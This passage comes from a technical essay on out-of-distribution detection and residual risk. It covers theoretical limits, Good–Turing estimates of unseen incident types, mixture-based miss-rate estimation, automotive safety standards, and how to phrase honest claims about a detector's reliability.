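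The amount of data needed can also be impossibly large. If ID cases were spread evenly over a range ten times as wide as the gap, a few dozen cases would cover most of it. With such a range in each of 100 dimensions, the learner would need more than 10^100 cases. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, which presumably makes the problem much easier, but the theorem doesn't show how much easier.

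New inputs may also not differ from known ones in what the detector measures. The best detector on NINCO missed nearly all the fur seals, which shows that a network can place them together with sea lions even though they are different animals.

### No free lunch

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, for rich enough lists, no number of ID cases is sufficient for every pair. A list is rich enough if, for every n, its pairs divide some set of n points into ID and outlier regions in every possible way, and if it allows any distribution of probability within each region.

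In a simplified version of one of their other examples, the ID cases are the whole numbers from 1 to 2,000 with one number left out, all equally likely, and the outlier is always the missing number. After a learner has seen 999 ID cases, at least 1,001 of the numbers are still unseen, and any of these could be the outlier. If the learner flags all the unseen numbers, it flags at least half of the ID cases, and if it accepts them all, it misses the outlier every time. More data would help here, but the list also contains longer ranges, so for any sample size it includes a pair for which that sample is too small.

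In the worst case, the risk is at least the smaller of *π* and (1 − *π*)/2. When *π*, the fraction of inputs that are outliers, is at most a third, this bound equals *π*, which is also the risk of a detector that never raises an alarm. So for such a list, no learner with a fixed amount of data can guarantee a lower risk than using no detector.

The theorems cover the worst case, in which an opponent picks the pair after seeing how the learner works. Garov and Chaudhuri note that ordinary tests have no such opponent, and they expect more favourable results from an average-case theory. They suggest that practical detectors work as well as they do because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as gaps. That is plausible, but it also means that a good benchmark result may depend on properties the next outlier lacks. An average-case theory would also require another assumption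 about outliers, namely how likely each pair is.

### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

These theorems apply to every detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (an extended version of a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML), Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a narrower and more practical criticism. Most detectors use a classifier trained only on ID classes, and score an input either by how far its features (the network's internal numbers) are from those of the training data or by how unsure the network is of the class. Neither distance nor uncertainty is the same as coming from a different distribution.

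A network may give new inputs the same features as familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. It could tell cats from aeroplanes without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so it gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.54 for detecting dogs.

Networks learn more distinctions as they grow, but the improvement is slow. To estimate the best result any feature-based detector could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the features of both ImageNet images and outliers, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from a very large network trained on images from the web, the classifier fell more than 5% short of the maximum AUROC on a difficult outlier set. Calling this error irreducible, as they do, is too strong, because their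 classifier could draw only a flat boundary between the two groups and a curved one might have separated them better.

A network produces hundreds of features, and most are irrelevant to any given set of outliers. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated one outlier set from the ID data, Mahalanobis improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one set made detection worse on two others, textures and plants. The result is similar to the table of 100 measurements, but with real images instead of normally distributed numbers. In both cases, a detector does far better when it concentrates on the right directions, but we can identify those directions only from the outliers.

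Detectors that use uncertainty to identify outliers can flag ID images by mistake and miss real outliers. An ordinary photograph may show several objects, in which case high uncertainty about its label is correct. These detectors separated such ID images from outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also often assign high confidence to outliers. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, the detectors missed more than 60% of outliers on average when set to accept 95% of ID images.

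Some of the examples are weaker than they look. Every method did about as well as guessing on a set of striped textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found a zebra among them, and zebras are an ImageNet class. In another example, detectors for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another missed over 95% of cases from a second collection of sentence pairs. But that collection has the same task and the same three answers, so accepting its cases may do no harm.

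Li and colleagues also examine the usual remedies. Adding an "unseen" class to the classifier helps only if its examples resemble the later outliers. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, trained with cups and skyscrapers as the unseen class, recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters or mice. Training on auxiliary outliers improved detection on most outlier sets with new classes, but it cut the classifier's accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions by more than 10%. Methods that measure uncertainty about the network's parameters get worse at detection as ID data accumulate, because this uncertainty fades even though outliers are no less common.

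Modelling the ID data directly doesn't make a detector good against every kind of outlier either. In one of their examples, ID cases are normal with mean 0 and outliers are normal with mean 2. A model with the correct mean gives higher outlier scores to values farther from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model with a mean that is far too low gives higher scores to higher values, which happens to suit these outliers, and its AUROC is 0.92. If the outliers had a mean of −2, the second model would do far worse than guessing.

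The proposed solution is to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is the right quantity, but computing it requires knowing how probable the input would be under that other distribution. Li and colleagues acknowledge much the same difficulty with the "unseen" class, whose examples would have to represent future outliers, which they say is unrealistic in many cases. Their criticism shows that many detectors rely on poor assumptions about future outliers, but a method that answered a better question would still have to assume something about them.

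### From stand-ins to unforeseen cases

A detector that catches every stand-in in a test could still miss every unforeseen case, as the short proof shows. Testers can infer something about unforeseen cases only by assuming a link between them and the stand-ins. They could assume, as discussed earlier, that tested and future perturbation families are independent draws from one distribution. But they can check such an assumption only against cases they already know about.

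Suppose there is a gap, so that every outlier lies at least a certain distance from every ID case. The cautious learner then misses no outliers, and the tester needs only ID data to measure its false alarms. Stand-ins now serve to test the assumption of a gap. One that lies inside the gap refutes it, but finding none there, even among a thousand, does not prove it. Unlabelled data from actual use can supply some of the missing information, but relying on it requires other assumptions.

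The link can also come from the way a detector works. In the example of the 100 measurements, a tester might try only a rise of 3 in measurement 1. The chi-square test catches 16% of these cases. Because it treats all measurements alike, it will also catch 16% when any other measurement rises by 3, even if the tester never considered that change. The detector that monitors measurement 1 catches 85%, but that figure doesn't apply to rises in the other measurements. The lower score is therefore more informative about an unforeseen change, provided that the change is a rise of 3 in a single measurement.

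Neural networks rarely have such a clear symmetry, but a tester can still look for changes that don't affect a detector's score, without guessing what will go wrong in the world. For example, extra weight doesn't change the score of the robot's nearest-state detector until the box moves differently.

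## Can unforeseen cases be measured without being described?

Statisticians can use the records of a deployed system to estimate how often new kinds of events occur and how many outliers a detector misses. They do not need a list of what might go wrong, because the system meets outliers whether or not anyone has foreseen them. These estimates need weaker assumptions than a test on stand-in outliers does, but they all assume that the future will resemble the recorded period.

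### How often does something new turn up?

Suppose a company runs a fleet of warehouse robots. Whenever a robot meets something outside its training data, a technician logs the incident and its cause. After 2,000 incidents, the log contains many common causes, such as torn packaging, and 12 causes that have occurred once. The chance that the next incident has a cause not yet in the log is then about 12/2,000, or 0.6%. This is the Good–Turing estimate.

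Leaving out one incident at a time shows why the estimate works. For 12 of the 2,000 incidents, the cause does not appear among the other 1,999, so 0.6% of the incidents would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) explains the estimate in the same way.

The algebra is short. A cause with probability *p* is absent from *n* independent incidents with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the absent causes have an expected total probability of

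Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The expected number of causes seen exactly once, divided by *n*, is

Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

These sums differ only by a factor of 1 − *p* in each term, which is close to 1 for rare causes. McAllester and Schapire (2000) prove in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that the estimate is on average too high by at most 1/*n*, which is 0.05 percentage points for this log.

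Alan Turing devised the method during the Second World War while working on Enigma, the German navy's cipher machine. Its operators picked three-letter sequences from a book and tended to repeat them, for example because the book fell open at a creased page. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current sequence had been used before. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

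The 0.6% includes causes that somebody had foreseen but that had not yet occurred. Suppose the engineers listed the hazards they expected before the log began, and 9 of the 12 causes that occurred only once are on that list. The same reasoning then gives 3/2,000, or 0.15%, as the chance that the next incident has a cause that is in neither the log nor the list. This is close to a measured rate of unknown unknowns, and nobody had to describe the causes still to come to obtain it, although technicians did have to describe the ones that occurred.

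The estimate also gives the share of future outliers that belong to kinds already tested, which was the unknown number in the earlier formula for the overall miss rate. Suppose testers try the detector on every logged cause, in proportion to how often each occurs, and it misses 10% of the cases. Even if it misses every incident with a new cause, its overall miss rate will be about 0.994 × 10% + 0.6%, or 10.5%.

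### How far off could the estimate be?

An estimate based on 12 causes is uncertain. McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true chance of a new type is no greater than the estimate plus

(2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/*δ*)/*n*).

For 2,000 incidents and 95% confidence, this adds 20.6 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 21%. With that limit, the worst-case miss rate in the example rises from 10.5% to 29%. The company would need a log of about 850,000 incidents to reduce the added term to one percentage point. McAllester and Schapire also give a two-sided bound, but its margin for this log is more than 100 points in each direction, so it excludes no possible value.

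The bounds are loose partly because they hold for every possible distribution of causes. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, call the two-sided one "not useful for practical purposes" and compare several approximate intervals. For a log like this one, their preferred rule gives

0.6% ± 1.96 × √(*N*₁ + 2*N*₂)/*n*,

where *N*₁ is the number of causes seen once and *N*₂ the number seen twice. If six causes occurred twice, the interval runs from 0.1% to 1.1%. The rule did well in simulations with three families of distributions, but it carries no guarantee for a particular log. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), some assumption about the distribution is necessary even to ensure that the estimate's relative error shrinks as the log grows.

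*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) proposes an estimator with far less bias than Good–Turing. Using it would make little difference here, because Good–Turing's bias is already at most 0.05 points and the interval is one point wide.

Dependence between incidents is a more serious problem. For each of two celebrities, Chang and colleagues used half of the tweets to predict how many new words would appear in the other half. The actual number was above the predicted interval. They suggest this happened because some topics come up in only one tweet.

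Robot incidents can cluster in the same way. If a new kind of shipping label confuses the robots forty times in one afternoon, the log gains forty entries with the same cause. The label was unforeseen that morning, but it doesn't count as a cause seen once, so the estimate will be too low unless the company counts the forty entries as one incident.

### What counts as a type?

The estimate also depends on how finely the log divides causes. Few incidents will be of a new type if all sensor faults count as one type, but many will be if each combination of sensor, fault and temperature counts as its own type.

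Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how strong this effect is. They measure how much of a system's expected use falls in states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. In one application, recognising people's activities from wearable sensors, they divided 1,533 five-second recordings of two people and found 14 states by activity, 44 when they added the sensor's tilt, and 78 when they added the intensity of movement. With a still finer division of wearable data, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples.

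Pal and colleagues found about 95% again when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code, and they take this agreement as a sign that the problem is general. The agreement is weak evidence, because dividing the data finely enough can push the figure towards 100%, and 275 admissions can include at most 55 diagnoses with five or more cases. They also set each state's probability equal to its share of the sample, which gives a state with no examples a probability of zero. The 95% therefore measures how thinly the recorded cases are spread, and is not a Good–Turing estimate of the probability of unseen states.

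No two photographs are identical, so each is a type seen once and the estimate is always 100%. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* replaces types with distances, counting a case as new if no other case lies within a chosen distance of it. Someone has to choose that distance and a way to measure it. If distances are measured with a network that places fur seals among sea lions, the first fur seal will not count as new.

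### Residual risk in software

Software testers have used the estimate for a similar purpose. A fuzzer is a program that feeds generated inputs to another program to try to make it fail. If the fuzzer runs for a week and finds no failures, its user would like to know how much risk remains. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this as a problem of discovering species. Each input belongs to a species, such as the path it takes through the code, and the number of species seen exactly once is used to estimate how likely the next input is to reveal a new one.

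*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new species as an upper bound on the risk of an error when none has appeared. The bound holds because an input that exposed the first error would belong to a new species. Böhme checked the estimates by running a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months, and found that the estimates became more accurate as testing continued.

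The result applies to inputs from the fuzzer, which may differ from the inputs that users or attackers supply. Many fuzzers also use what they have found to choose new inputs, which makes particular errors easier to reach later. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and proposes estimators that allow for it. The incidents in a robot fleet's log come from actual use, but the company cannot hold the conditions fixed.

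### Measuring misses without labels

The Good–Turing estimate concerns how often new things occur, whether or not a detector catches them. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found a way to estimate the share of outliers a detector catches even if nobody knows which cases are outliers. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee that holds with high probability and up to a small error.)

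Their example is a system that sorts insects from freshwater samples. The scientists have a clean set of images that contains only the species the system knows. They also have an unlabelled mixed set from the field, in which a share *α* of the insects belong to other species, which Liu and colleagues call aliens. Every alarm on the mixed set comes from either a known insect or an alien, so

mixed alarm rate = (1 − *α*) × clean alarm rate + *α* × share of aliens caught.

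Rearranging gives

share of aliens caught = [mixed alarm rate − (1 − *α*) × clean alarm rate] / *α*.

Suppose *α* is 10%, and the detector flags 5% of the clean set and 13% of the mixed set. Out of 1,000 mixed cases, 900 are known insects and 100 are aliens. The known insects should produce 45 alarms. The detector raises 130, so the other 85 must come from the aliens, although nobody knows which alarms those are. The detector therefore catches 85% of the aliens and misses 15%.

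A user cannot limit the miss rate with ID data alone, but the mixed set also contains outliers. Repeating the calculation at every threshold gives the distribution of the outliers' scores. The user can then choose the highest threshold that keeps the estimated miss rate within a target such as 5%.

A poor detector can meet that target only by raising many false alarms. In *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the work, the false alarm rate on six public datasets ranged from 0.06% to 85% when the target was to catch 95% of aliens.

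The method also needs a lot of data, because dividing by *α* magnifies every error. When *α* is 10%, a one-percentage-point error in the mixed alarm rate changes the estimated catch rate by ten points. With 10,000 cases in each set, the 85% in the example has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

Liu and colleagues prove that the miss rate will exceed the target by no more than *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, if each set contains more than

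½ × ln(2/(1 − √(1 − *δ*))) × (1/*ε*)² × ((2 − *α*)/*α*)²

cases. With *α* at 10% and both *ε* and *δ* at 5%, that is about 315,000 cases per set. If only 1% of cases are aliens, it is about 35 million. In practice, fewer may do. With 10,000 artificial cases in each set and a target of catching 98% of aliens, the method caught 97.5% on average when *α* was 10%, and 93% when *α* was 1%.

### Where does the share of aliens come from?

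The calculation requires a value for *α*, which the alarm rates do not determine. The table shows what the same rates, 5% on clean data and 13% on mixed data, would imply for different values of *α*.

| Assumed share of aliens | Implied share of aliens caught |
|---|---|
| 8.4% | 100% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 15% | 58% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 100% | 13% |

The share of aliens can't be below 8.4%, because the detector would then have caught more aliens than there were. The data don't rule out any larger share. Liu and colleagues explain in the 2022 paper that if one value of *α* fits the data, so does every larger one, because some of the cases that look ordinary could be aliens. They cite a proof that, for most kinds of clean data, no method can give a useful upper limit on *α* without further assumptions.

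An upper limit on the share, taken from another source, is enough. If the true share is 10% and the scientists assume 20%, they will estimate a catch rate of 45% when it is really 85%, which is a cautious error. However, assuming too high a share also leads to a stricter threshold. On the six datasets, assuming a share up to one point too high raised the false alarm rate by as much as 25 points.

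Liu and colleagues also tested nine ways of estimating *α* from the data. These methods estimate the smallest share of aliens that fits, which is right only if aliens can be told apart from ordinary cases. Suppose *α* is 10%, the detector always catches half of the aliens, and the other half get the same scores as ordinary cases. An estimator that uses those scores will put *α* at 5%, because it leaves out the aliens that the detector can't tell from ordinary cases, which are the ones a safety engineer most needs to count. The detector will then appear to catch every alien, when at a 5% false alarm rate it really catches 52.5%.

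Experts could instead inspect a random sample of field data. If they examined 500 insects and found 50 aliens, they could estimate *α*, but they could also check directly how many of those 50 the detector had flagged. The mixture method is more useful when the share is known from elsewhere, such as earlier surveys of the same streams.

The clean set must also still represent ordinary cases. If the laboratory lighting has changed and the detector now flags 7% of known insects instead of 5%, the same 13% alarm rate means it catches only 67% of aliens.

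Future aliens must come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set, although their share of the data may change. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for insect surveys but not where an adversary chooses the aliens. Even without an adversary, the 85% is an average over current aliens. The detector could miss every member of a species that makes up 1% of aliens, and the average would fall by less than a percentage point.

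### Freeze the detector and wait

Freezing a detector and looking up its stored scores after a surprise, as suggested earlier, tests it on unforeseen cases only if the team adds two safeguards. Before the test begins, the team saves a dated list of every kind of outlier it has described. When someone later recognises an outlier, a person who cannot see its score judges whether it fits any kind on the list, and the team counts only outliers that fit none.

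The dated list guards against hindsight, since people may feel after an accident that they had expected something like it. The person who judges whether a case fits the list must not see the detector's score, because a vague entry such as "sensor fault" leaves room for choice, and a judge who knew the score would be tempted to count an embarrassing miss as a known kind.

The greatest weakness is that people are more likely to notice an outlier when the detector flags it. Suppose 100 unforeseen outliers occur and the detector catches 60. If the staff recognise all 60 but only 10 of the 40 it missed, they will record 10 misses in 70 cases, a miss rate of 14% when the true rate is 40%.

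One remedy is to have some staff look for outliers without seeing the detector's alarms. Suppose they find 40, of which the detector also flagged 30, and the detector flagged 60 outliers in all. The detector caught 75% of the outliers that the staff found. If the staff and the detector find outliers independently, it also caught 75% of all outliers, so there were 80 in total and both missed 10. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. But outliers that are hard for the detector to notice may well be hard for people too, in which case both missed more than 10 and the detector's true miss rate is above 25%.

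Another remedy is to check a random sample of the inputs that raised no alarm. Suppose a system processes a million inputs in a year, and reviewers find 400 real outliers among the alarms. They then examine 1% of the other inputs, nearly 10,000 cases, and find two more outliers. This suggests that the detector missed about 200 outliers, or 33% of the total. But because the sample contained only two, the detector could plausibly have missed anywhere from 24 to 722, or 6% to 64%. Reviewers may also fail to recognise some outliers, which would then go uncounted.

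### Rare harms and changing conditions

Waiting works best for surprises that are frequent and mild. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots runs day and night, and a severe kind of surprise happens once in ten million robot-hours. The fleet will see about one every 14 months. By the earlier calculation for perturbation families, a tester needs 59 independent cases without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 5%. Collecting them would take this fleet about 67 years, much longer than the robots would stay in service.

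The Good–Turing estimate has a related limit, because it counts a blocked wheel and a fatal collision equally. New causes might account for 0.6% of incidents but most of the harm. Pal and colleagues define a version that weights each state by its consequences, but nobody can sensibly weight a state that no one has described.

Changing conditions affect all of these methods. If the company starts to handle frozen food, estimates from its old log will understate the rate of new causes. A tester can check for such changes by using the first half of the log to predict how many incidents in the second half will have causes absent from the first, much as Chang and colleagues did with tweets. If there are many more of these incidents than predicted, conditions have changed or incidents come in bursts. A good match shows that the estimate has worked so far, but conditions may still change.

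### Does uncertainty have a probability?

The economist Frank Knight argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that people confuse risk with uncertainty. Risk, in Knight's sense, is "a quantity susceptible of measurement", like the chance that a house of a certain type will burn down this year. Under uncertainty, nobody has a basis for measuring the probability. An unknown unknown seems a clear case of uncertainty, since it is hard to see how anyone could assign a probability to an event that no one has conceived of.

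It is possible to measure how often unforeseen cases happen without describing any of them. The Good–Turing estimate from the log puts the combined probability of all new causes at about 0.6%, though nobody can say how likely any particular one is.

The answer is partial because the 0.6% applies only while incidents keep coming from the same distribution, and the log cannot be used to calculate the probability that they will. A follower of Knight could reply that this only replaces uncertainty about the next incident with uncertainty about the conditions that produce it. That seems right, but the replacement is still useful because a company may have good reasons to expect a stable year in its warehouse even if it cannot guess what the next odd incident will be. Turing's estimate for Enigma depended on a similar stability, since it reflected the operators' habits and the creases in one book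 and could have become wrong as soon as a new book was introduced.

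## What may a claim about a detector's reliability say?

Engineers test a detector so that someone can decide whether a system is safe to use. That person usually sees a short claim rather than the test data, so the claim's wording matters. It needs to specify first which of three different things the detector does: identify new inputs, identify the model's errors, or prevent harm.

### New, wrong or dangerous

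Suppose a car brakes when its model sees a pedestrian, and the training data contained no snow and no reflective costumes.

| Situation | New input? | Model wrong? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow lies on the road, and the model finds the pedestrian | Yes | No | No |
| On a clear day, the model overlooks a pedestrian while the car waits at a light | No | Yes | No |
| On a clear day, the model overlooks a pedestrian in the car's path | No | Yes | Yes |
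| The model overlooks a person in a reflective costume, and the alarm comes too late to brake | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A detector that raises an alarm in the first and last situations has a perfect record at detecting novelty, but it has caught only one of the model's three errors and prevented no harm.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge a detector by how well it catches the model's errors. They call the inputs a model gets right the model's "scope", and the task of finding all other inputs "out-of-model-scope detection". They consider novelty only an ambiguous proxy for error. When they moderately brightened some CIFAR-10 photographs, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 13 points but stayed above 80%, so it is unclear whether a detector should reject such images.

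To test the proxy, they simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels to reject every outlier and accept every ordinary image. They paired each of three image collections with nine outlier sets: three with new classes, three with altered images, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool the model. With two networks, this made 54 tests. When the outliers were new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median test, because the other errors were on ordinary images. It did worse on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

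Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors. The one that caught the largest share of errors did not stand out in the same way at catching outliers, so ranking detectors on outliers can mislead a user who cares about errors.

The 93% also depends on the proportion of outliers in the test. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of ordinary images and on every image of a new class. In a test with 10,000 of each, it makes 10,500 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of them. If only one image in a thousand is an outlier, a million images produce 49,950 errors on ordinary images and 1,000 on outliers, and the same detector catches about 2% of the errors.

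This supports Guérin and colleagues' case, but novelty still matters. Developers can measure the 5% error rate on ordinary images before release and design the system around it, but they cannot do this for unforeseen inputs. Judging detectors by errors does not solve that problem, since a tester still has to choose the inputs and know the right answers for them.

Later work has partly adopted the proposal. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds, counts a detector as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is OOD. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) objects that most evaluations still treat outliers separately from errors on ordinary data, and calls for a joint score for the whole system.

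Novelty has a larger role in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of the 2022 paper's four authors. The later paper still defines the aim as rejecting incorrect predictions, but it recommends three complementary monitors. Its application is a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor would check that conditions such as the weather are within the operating domain specified by the system's designers. Another would look for images that are within that domain but unlike the training data. The third would look for signs in the network's internal values or outputs that it is failing, even on a familiar image.

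Even the error standard is hard to apply to a robot. Haider and colleagues point out that there is usually no known correct action for each step, whereas a picture has a correct label. They therefore judged their detectors by whether a warning came in time to prevent a fall. This test is closest to what a safety engineer needs, but its result depends on both the detector and the fallback, which is what the system does after an alarm.

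### How safety engineers handle what they cannot list

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard introduced earlier, sets its target in terms of harm. It aims to reduce the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level, since nobody can show that there are none left. The process has roughly these steps:

1. The developers identify hazards and set an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk they will tolerate. ISO's 2021 draft gives the example of one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics.
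2. They look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that could make the system behave dangerously, and modify the system where necessary.
3. They test the known hazardous scenarios one by one.
4. They estimate the remaining risk from unknown scenarios. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests among the recommended methods.
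5. After release, they monitor the vehicles and check whether the risk estimate was accurate.

Suppose the criterion is at most one dangerous event per million kilometres. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of driving three million kilometres without such an event would be e⁻³, or about 5%. A fleet that drives that far without one therefore meets the criterion with 95% confidence, and nobody has to describe the scenarios it encountered. The result applies to the whole vehicle, with that software and on roads like those it drove, so it does not show whether the detector contributed anything.

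Progress is harder to measure by counting scenarios. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* points out that the standard's four areas represent numbers of scenarios, not the risk they pose. Discovering a thousand very rare hazards may therefore reduce the risk less than discovering one common hazard. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are.

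ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers risks from the AI components of road vehicles, mainly components based on machine learning. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks.

Both documents are current as of December 2026, but ISO is revising them. According to ISO's project record, the revision of ISO 21448:2022 reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 has been due for revision since 10 February 2026. ISO has abandoned two proposals for new parts in the same format, and on 7 October it registered two parts of a full international standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements. A separate technical report on measuring AI safety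 in road vehicles has been in progress since June, according to *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

### The argument behind a claim

Safety engineers use an assurance case to explain why they consider a system safe. It is a structured argument that connects a claim to evidence and states the assumptions in between. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) cites an ISO definition of a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits both the value of a clearly defined property and the uncertainty about that value. "The detector is reliable" does not meet this definition because it gives neither limit.

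Burton and Herd, who are also among the authors of the robot-arm study, state the main claim for a machine-learning system roughly as

P(the output breaks a guarantee, given that the assumptions hold) ≤ acceptable limit.

A guarantee might be that the system locates dangerous objects to within 20 centimetres, and an assumption might be that the vehicle stays on certain roads. The probability that the system meets the guarantee depends on how often each input occurs in use, which nobody fully knows for an open road. Testers therefore estimate that probability from a sample, and Burton and Herd call the possible difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the "assurance gap".

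A confidence argument gives reasons to trust the assurance case itself. Burton and Herd use a version from 2011 that covers three kinds of assertion. Asserted context is the claim that the background information is valid, asserted solution is the claim that the evidence is sound and appropriate, and asserted inference is the claim that the conclusion follows from the evidence. For each, engineers must give grounds for believing it, identify the remaining doubts, and show that those doubts are too small to matter.

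Haider and colleagues apply this scheme to OOD detectors. The table fills it in with the results of their robot-arm study.

| Assertion | What the engineers must show | What the five stand-ins contribute | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | They understand which unknown situations can occur | Examples of possible changes | Whether future changes will resemble them |
| Solution | The evidence shows that the detector finds such situations | Detection rates for five changes | Whether those rates apply to other changes |
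| Inference | The detector and the fallback together reduce harm | Stopping the arm could have prevented 151 of 198 falls | Whether stopping will help after other changes |

Stand-ins mainly supply evidence for the asserted solution. Even perfect results on them would not settle whether the asserted context holds, because the testers chose the stand-ins using their own understanding of possible changes.

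More trials reduce only some of the uncertainty about a detector's reliability. Burton and Herd distinguish four levels of uncertainty. The first two concern random variation and the strength of belief that the evidence supports, and testers can express them with variances and confidence intervals. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete, and the fourth whether anyone understands the structure that produces the events. Burton and Herd expect that confidence at the third and fourth levels will be hard to achieve for OOD detection, because outliers are rare and hard to define. A test with 10,000 heavy boxes would give a very narrow confidence interval but leave the uncertainty at these two levels almost unchanged.

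They recommend dedicated tests, including tests on artificial data, to improve the evidence on effectiveness. They also recommend experiments on how often OOD inputs occur and whether those inputs cause errors. If most failures happen on ordinary inputs, even an excellent OOD detector will do little for safety.

Because some doubts will remain at release, Burton and Herd call for continuous assurance, in which developers collect observations in operation and use them to revise the argument. If a vehicle meets a triggering condition that nobody had described, or if an assumption no longer holds, the developers may have to restrict the vehicle's use or withdraw it until they have a new argument. If experience supports the assumptions, they can gradually relax the restrictions. ISO added a clause on the operation phase to the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 for similar reasons.

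Continued monitoring can therefore provide some of the evidence that stand-ins cannot, because it shows which changes actually occur. That evidence comes only after people have begun to rely on the system, which is a good reason to start with a restricted use in which surprises do little damage.

### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a manufacturer reads the robot-arm study and advertises that PEDM, the study's dynamics-based detector, "detects unknown situations with an AUROC of 0.90". The number is correct, but readers would probably think the study showed much more than it did.

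"Unknown situations" suggests all of them, or at least a representative sample, when the researchers had picked five changes to the environment. "Detects" suggests a useful alarm, although this AUROC includes the steps after a fall, and the average hides the differences between the changes. A better claim would be:

The researchers tested PEDM in a simulated box-moving task under five changes they chose: a bigger box, a heavier box, a sphere, a box near the table's edge and a moving box. With a threshold that 99% of separate ordinary steps passed, PEDM warned in time of 122 of the 151 preventable falls, but of only 13 of the 30 with the heavier box. A similar overall rate can be expected under other changes only if they resemble these five in kind, strength and frequency.

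This version replaces the AUROC with a count of timely warnings, because the buyer of a robot presumably wants to prevent falls. Someone who only wants to compare detectors could keep the AUROC, but should still name the five changes and give the worst result. For PEDM, the worst AUROC was 0.77, with the box near the table's edge. A different change was worst by timely warnings, so a claim that reports a worst case has to specify the measure.

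A detector may do worse on an untested change than on the worst tested one. Some detectors with good averages on photographs missed nearly every image of a particular class, and PEDM could likewise do much worse on another change to the robot's environment than it did on the heavier box. The figure of 13 in 30 is also uncertain. If the episodes are independent, the 95% interval for the share of such falls that PEDM would catch runs from about 27% to 61%.

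A buyer would also want to know how often the robot stops for no reason. The study does not report this, so an honest claim cannot include it, and the buyer should ask for it.

The last part of the claim matters most for unforeseen situations because it states the assumption that any wider use of the result depends on. Someone who knows the warehouse can then challenge that assumption. For example, a manager who knows that the boxes vary far more in weight than in shape would have reason to expect a lower rate than 122 in 151.

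### Is such a claim too narrow to be useful?

A manager who has to decide whether to deploy the robots may object that a result about five simulated changes does not seem to answer that question. The objection is partly right, because careful wording provides no evidence about a sixth change, and the claim gives no miss rate for unforeseen situations to a buyer who needs one.

However, the decision may not require that number. Suppose a fleet's records show one unforeseen outlier per 10,000 robot-hours, and one in five of these would injure someone if nothing intervened, which gives one injury per 50,000 hours. If the company accepts at most one per million hours, the detector and the fallback together must prevent at least 95% of these injuries. A test on five families cannot support that figure because, by the earlier calculation, a detector that caught all five could still miss up to 45%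 of further families, even if those came from the same distribution.

Now suppose the company slows the robots down and keeps people out of their area, so that only one unforeseen outlier in a hundred would injure someone. Even without a detector, the robots would then cause one injury per million hours, which meets the limit. The narrow claim is enough here because the detector only adds protection.

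The one-in-a-hundred figure also has to hold for outliers that nobody has described. It is easier to defend than a miss rate if it rests on a physical limit. For example, a light, slow robot cannot hit anyone very hard, whatever makes it go wrong. Burton and Herd suggest a similar simplification for a system that recognises pedestrians, requiring it to detect every obstacle, human or not. The system would then not have to recognise a person in a strange costume as a person to avoid a collision.

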